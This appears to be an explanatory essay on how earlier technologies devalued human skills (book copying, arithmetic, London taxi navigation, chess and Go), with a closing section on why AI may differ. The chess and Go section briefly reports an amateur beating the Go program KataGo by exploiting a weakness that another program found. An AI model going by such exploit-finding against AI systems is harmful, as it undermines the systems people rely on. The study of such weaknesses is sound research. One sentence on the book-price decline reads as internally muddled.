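Machines have taken over prized skills before, and some cases are old enough to show who gained and who lost. The printing press took over copying from scribes, and machines took over arithmetic from human calculators. London taxi drivers lost much of the advantage of knowing every street. Chess and Go masters can no longer match the best programs, but they have kept their audiences.

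### Scribes and the printing press

In fourteenth-century Paris, a customer ordered a book from a bookseller, choosing the text, the script and the material. The bookseller then hired a scribe, an illustrator and a binder. Scribes advertised their skills by hanging sheets of sample scripts outside their doors, according to Smarthistory's *Making books for profit in medieval times*. The work took skill but rarely made anyone rich. One scribe ended a Dutch chronicle by complaining that he never wanted to produce another book for so little money.

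The printing press took over the copying of books. The Italian scholar Benedetto Brugnoli said that twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred had copied in a year. If he was right, each worker produced at least sixty times as much as before.

Nobody counted scribes, but some of them dated the books they copied. History of Information's *From About 1440 -1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased* quotes the historian Paul Needham's totals for these dated manuscripts, which rose from 361 in 1426–30 to 1,035 in 1466–70, then fell to 309 in 1486–90. Copying by hand was therefore still growing almost two decades after Gutenberg set up his press in about 1450, before shrinking by 70% in twenty years. The totals don't show what scribes earned, and they are only a rough guide to professional work because many students copied books for their own use.

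Many scribes went to work in printing shops. This was risky, since only 23 of the hundred or so printing houses that had operated in Venice by 1490 were active in the following decade. The Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges became a printer and went back to copying when his press failed. By the sixteenth century, scribes copied little except huge choir books and luxury copies for rich clients. But people still had to write letters, contracts and accounts by hand. Goertz describes a new fashion for handwriting after print arrived in *The Calligrapher Clément Perret*, and in Italy, writing masters made a living teaching handwriting.

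### Did print cheapen learning?

Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, wrote the best-known defence of scribes, *In Praise of Scribes*, in 1492. He argued that copying by hand was in many ways better than printing, and preferred vellum, which is made from animal skin, because it lasts longer than paper. He then had the treatise printed. *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing* (Brann, 1979) describes him as one of printing's most vigorous supporters, and History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage* notes that he had also used print to expand his abbey's library. Part of his case for copying was that it was good for the monks who did it, a benefit they would not get from a faster press.

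Filippo de Strata, a friar near Venice who copied manuscripts himself, asked the city's ruler to ban printing in about 1474. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*, he complained that printers were putting scribes out of work and selling books full of errors, and that people who could barely speak Italian properly would now feel qualified to teach Latin.

De Strata had an obvious interest in the matter, but he was partly right about the errors. The first printed edition of Ovid's works was very inaccurate, yet it drove a far better edition off the market because it came out a few months earlier. *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025) also finds that printing encouraged shorter and simpler books for poorer and less literate readers. De Strata saw this as a debasement of learning, but it benefited readers who had never been able to afford a book.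 The same study finds that print made a greater variety of books available.

### Why professors' pay rose

For *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, Dittmar (2019) collected prices from more than 1,600 book sales between 1460 and 1625. In the 1460s, 200 pages cost a labourer close to 100 days' wages. By 1600 they cost less than one day's wages. The estimated average fall of 2.4% a year implies a smaller drop over that period, of about 97%. Competition between printers was part of the reason. Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report in an article for the London School of Economics that book prices in a city fell by 25% when another printer set up there.

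Cheap books might have hurt professors, who had been selling access to knowledge that few people could afford to own. Dittmar used payroll records from seven Italian universities to see what happened to their pay. Printing reached Rome in the late 1460s and other Italian cities in the 1470s. The table gives professors' annual salaries as a multiple of what a skilled building worker earned in a year:

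| Period | Average professor | Median professor |
|---|---|---|
| 1425–49 | 1.87 | 0.98 |
| 1450–74 | 1.93 | 0.94 |
| 1475–99 | 2.87 | 1.36 |
| 1500–24 | 3.46 | 1.74 |
| 1525–49 | 3.66 | 2.07 |

Skilled workers' advantage over unskilled workers hardly changed, so the rise was specific to highly educated people. Average pay rose by 88% for professors of science and medicine and by 65% for other professors. Professors of rhetoric, poetry and classical languages had been gaining on their colleagues before print, but that trend weakened afterwards.

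Dittmar's explanation is that print made ideas easier to combine and carried scholars' reputations further. Authors earned little from their books because other printers pirated them. But universities and rulers competed to employ famous scholars, so a professor could turn recognition into a salary. In the Italian records, pay rose by more than 60% when a professor published another scientific or mathematical work. Most professors never published anything, so this estimate comes from few people. Being first also mattered, and Galileo rushed his telescope discoveries into print in 1610 because he feared someone else might publish them before him.

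The study is a preliminary draft, and its main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Italy's university cities all got presses within a few years of each other, so something else that changed in the 1470s could have raised professors' pay. The shift towards science is better evidence for the effect of print, because it also appears among professors at the same university in the same years. The scribes did not benefit, since the people whose pay rose had never made their living by copying.

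### How arithmetic became drudgery

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* traces how calculation sank from intellectual to mechanical work between about 1800 and 1970. In the eighteenth century, people told stories of the young Euler and Gauss doing sums in their heads, which they took as an early sign of genius.

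In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a project to calculate about 200,000 logarithms to at least 14 decimal places, to celebrate France's new decimal system. He had read Adam Smith's account of how a pin factory divides its work, and organised his staff in the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with mathematical training turned the formulas into numerical steps. Another 70 or 80, who knew only elementary arithmetic, carried them out.

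They could do this because the *method of differences* replaces hard calculations with additions. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences go up by 2 each time. The next difference must be 9, so the next square is 16 + 9 = 25. Anyone who can add can continue the list without knowing how to multiply. Logarithms don't follow such a neat pattern, but over a short stretch they come close enough for the same method to work. The mathematicians supplied the starting numbers, and each worker did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day.

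Prony noticed that the workers with "the most limited intelligence" made the fewest errors. The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could replace them and designed one, but it remained little more than a curiosity in his lifetime. Arithmetic had begun to lose its prestige decades before a reliable machine could do it, because Prony had shown that people with little education could do it if someone else planned the work.

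A job doing calculations could still lead to a good career. Edwin Dunkin started as a computer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged 17, working from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. He later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

### More machines and more people

Calculating machines came into wide use only from the 1870s, and at first they may have increased the number of people doing calculations. Daston gives the example of the British *Nautical Almanac*, which published astronomical tables for sailors. It had relied on well-paid people who often worked at home and knew only how to use logarithms. In the 1930s its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, replaced them with cheaper staff, including half a dozen unmarried women, who operated machines in an office.

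Comrie used to ask one man with a master's degree to calculate the Moon's transits and would get the finished tables four or five months later. With machines, six or seven people did the job, following 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Overall, the new system cost at least 20% less, partly because of low wages. However, calculating one set of tables for the Moon on a rented punched-card machine would cost £607 in the first year, compared with £500 by the old method.

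Writing those instructions and otherwise preparing the work for the machines and their operators took 20% to 30% of the total effort. Daston sees this planning as a rehearsal for computer programming. Expertise had moved from doing the sums to arranging them, and it mostly belonged to different people. The operators did the tiring work, and even an efficiency enthusiast at a French railway thought they could punch cards for only six and a half hours a day, and for no more than fourteen days in a row each month.

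By then, being quick at sums no longer impressed people much. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested a famous calculating prodigy against four cashiers from a Paris department store, and the best cashier won at multiplying small numbers. Prodigies like this one ended up performing in vaudeville.

Human computers were most numerous shortly before electronic computers replaced them. McLennan and Gainer (2012), in *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*, describe the women who did calculations at Langley, an American aeronautics laboratory that later became part of NASA. Langley had five in 1935, and by 1946 it had trained about 400. Their salaries in the 1940s ranged from $1,440 a year for a junior computer to $3,200 for a chief. Men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers on $2,600. The job still paid far better than teaching, where one of the women had earned $550.

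Electronic computers eventually made the profession of human computer obsolete, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018). Some of the women in the profession moved into the work that replaced it. Dorothy Vaughan, who had managed Langley's segregated section of African American computers, became an expert programmer, according to Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*. Christine Darden had already studied programming when Langley hired her in 1967. After five years without promotion, she transferred to research on sonic booms and became an engineer. People remember these two careers because they were successful, so we can't tell from them how many other women found equally good work.

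### London taxi drivers and the Knowledge

To drive a black cab anywhere in London, applicants have to pass the Knowledge, a series of oral exams on about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross. The examiner names two places and the candidate recites the shortest route from memory, street by street. Most who pass take three or four years, and many others give up. In return, only black cabs may pick up passengers who hail them in the street. Drivers of private-hire cars, or minicabs, take a much easier test but can carry only passengers who have booked.

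The Knowledge brought drivers some scientific fame. In 2000 the neuroscientist Eleanor Maguire and colleagues reported that part of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, was larger in London taxi drivers than in other people. A later study followed trainees and found that this part grew in those who qualified but not in those who failed. Cheap satellite navigation arrived a few years after the first study and gave anyone a good route across London without training.

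The number of licensed taxi drivers nevertheless stayed at around 25,000 for about another decade. Minicab drivers could now find almost any address, but they still weren't allowed to pick up someone who hailed them from the pavement. That restriction mattered much less after Uber came to London in 2012, because people on the pavement could book a car by phone in seconds. According to Transport for London's licensing figures, the number of private-hire drivers rose from about 65,000 in 2013–14 to more than 100,000 by 2016. The number of taxi drivers fell to about 17,000 by 2024. Far fewer people now qualify each year than a decade ago, and most of the remaining taxi drivers are over 50.

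The timing suggests that navigation alone did little harm to taxi drivers as long as the law protected part of their market. Neither technology can explain the whole decline, because the pandemic also emptied central London and emissions rules have made new cabs much more expensive.

Most London taxi drivers are self-employed, which makes their earnings hard to track, so the better evidence comes from the United States. In *Drivers of Disruption?* (2018), Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey compared cities that Uber entered at different times. They found that the hourly earnings of existing taxi drivers fell by about 10% relative to other cities, while the number of self-employed drivers grew. American drivers hadn't had to pass anything like the Knowledge, so their earnings probably fell more because of competition than because a rare skill had lost its value.

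Passengers may still admire a driver who has memorised the city, but they have less reason to pay extra for that skill. People who passed the Knowledge shortly before 2012 lost the most, because they had spent years studying and still had most of their careers ahead of them.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, by four games to one. Even champions now have almost no chance against the best chess and Go programs in normal play. In 2023, an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in 14 of 15 games, but only by exploiting a weakness that researchers had used another program to find. If people had valued champions only for the quality of their moves, they should have lost interest in them.

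Chess has become more popular despite strong programs. In December 2022 the largest chess website, Chess.com, passed 100 million registered members. A pandemic and a television series, *The Queen's Gambit*, contributed a lot to that growth. Spectators want to see one person beat another, which a machine's victory can't provide. The world title is also a positional good, so it remains scarce however well everyone plays.

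Prize money for the world chess championship has held up less well. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, and the players in the 2024 match shared $2.5 million, which is less than half as much after inflation. This isn't good evidence that machines caused the fall, because sponsorship changes for many reasons and the Cold War had made the earlier matches especially attractive. But it does show that a profession can keep its prestige while its income falls.

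Chess masters also lost their role of explaining to spectators who was winning. A program now shows this after every move, so even a beginner can see when the world champion has made a mistake. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and gave AI as one of his reasons, saying that even the best human player could no longer be at the top.

Go programs made professional players better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a program stronger than any human to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of players' decisions had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo's victories over top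 professionals. Players also became more likely to try moves that nobody had played in that position before, and these moves tended to be better than new moves had been in the past.

Go players may have been copying the programs, and a study that uses a program as the judge will favour players who imitate it. But these programs beat professionals almost every time, so playing more like them probably does mean playing better. The study compares the years before and after AlphaGo, so it can't rule out other causes, but nothing else in Go changed so much at that time.

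### Cheating and the need to watch

A phone can now play better chess than the world champion, so a brilliant move no longer proves that the player is brilliant. Organisers scan players for hidden devices and delay broadcasts so that nobody outside can pass a program's analysis to a player. In 2020 the Korean Go authorities gave a 13-year-old professional a one-year suspension for using AI in an online match.

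Suspicion also hurts players who may have done nothing wrong. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person. Nobody has shown that he cheated in that game. Employers have a similar problem with polished application letters, but chess organisers can at least put both players in the same room and search them.

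Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, took the opposite course. Its international federation allows chess programs because it couldn't realistically stop people from using them. Almost every game at the top level now ends in a draw, and few people outside the game follow it. Chess therefore kept its appeal where organisers could keep programs out and spectators could watch the players.

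### Who lost, and how long it took

| Skill | Did it lose prestige? | What gained instead? | Who bore the loss? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying books | Yes, except for luxury copies | Printing, teaching handwriting and probably scholarship | Scribes | About 20 years for most of the fall |
| Arithmetic | Yes, almost completely | Planning calculations, then programming | Well-paid human computers, later the machine operators | More than a century |
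| Finding routes in London | Not much | Nothing that pays a similar premium | Drivers who had passed the Knowledge | About ten years after Uber arrived |
| Playing chess and Go | Not in games between people | Preparing with programs | Correspondence players and some older masters | Effects appeared within a few years |

A skill seems to lose prestige when people mainly want the result. Few readers minded who had copied a book as long as they could read it, whereas chess fans care who made the move. The Knowledge, the test of London's streets that the city's taxi drivers memorise, falls somewhere in between, since passengers may admire the feat of memory but mostly want to reach their destination.

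In most of these cases, the gains from a neighbouring skill went largely to people other than those whose work was taken over. Professors gained from print while scribes lost their trade, and Comrie, not his dismissed home workers, planned the machines' work. A history of a skill can therefore end well even if many of the people who had that skill fared badly. Autor and Thompson's pay data since the 1970s also don't show how individuals fared, because they track occupations.

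These four cases may also give too cheerful a picture, because people like to tell stories in which experts adapt. Britain's hand-loom cotton weavers are a well-known exception. They numbered more than 200,000 in the 1820s but had almost disappeared by the 1860s, after decades of falling pay. Many kept weaving for less and less money because they had no better alternative nearby.

American telephone operators are a more useful test, because James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* follows individual women through census records. AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in one city after another between 1920 and 1940. Ten years after the change, women who had been operators were less likely to be working than similar women in cities that hadn't yet switched, and those who did work were more likely to have lower-paying jobs. Young women who would once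 have become operators fared better, and mostly found other work, such as secretarial jobs.

### Why AI may not follow the pattern

The printing press could copy a text but not write one, and a calculating machine couldn't decide what to calculate. People whose work was taken over by these machines could therefore move to related work that the machines couldn't do. AI may be able to do that related work too. Human computers could become programmers, but AI systems now write programs. A mathematician who loses a race to prove a theorem might turn to explaining proofs, but AI can already help with that. Taxi drivers could still drive after satellite navigation made their memory of the streets less valuable, but in some American cities they now face competition from driverless taxis.

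Suppose a displaced expert could move into any of five other fields, each with a 20% chance of losing its value to automation within ten years. If a different machine threatens each field, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If one technology threatens them all, so that all five keep their value or all five lose it, the chance is 20%, more than 600 times higher. Real cases lie between these extremes, but AI moves them towards the second.

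Chess suggests that working with the machine, the most popular way for experts to try to stay useful, may not protect them for long. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs, beating teams that included grandmasters. Many people took this as proof that skill at directing a program would remain valuable, but within about a decade the programs were so strong that a human partner added little or nothing. By contrast, the skill of arranging calculations, which Prony's small middle group already had in the 1790s, stayed valuable for about two centuries.

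But the difference is one of degree. Electronic computers also changed many occupations at once, and AI still does some things much better than others. Most people in 1930 couldn't have predicted that programming would become a large profession, so the lack of an obvious refuge today is weak evidence that none will appear. Some refuges can also last even if machines can do the work. Chess players kept their audience although programs play better, and licensing laws can reserve a task for people as long as those laws remain in force.

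Speed may be the bigger problem. When a skill loses its value over a century, most of the adjustment happens as young people choose other careers and older workers retire. When it happens in ten years, as it did for London's taxi drivers, people in the middle of their careers bear much more of the loss. A new profession may appear too late to help them. Comrie's home workers lost their jobs around 1930, and programming didn't employ large numbers of people until decades later.
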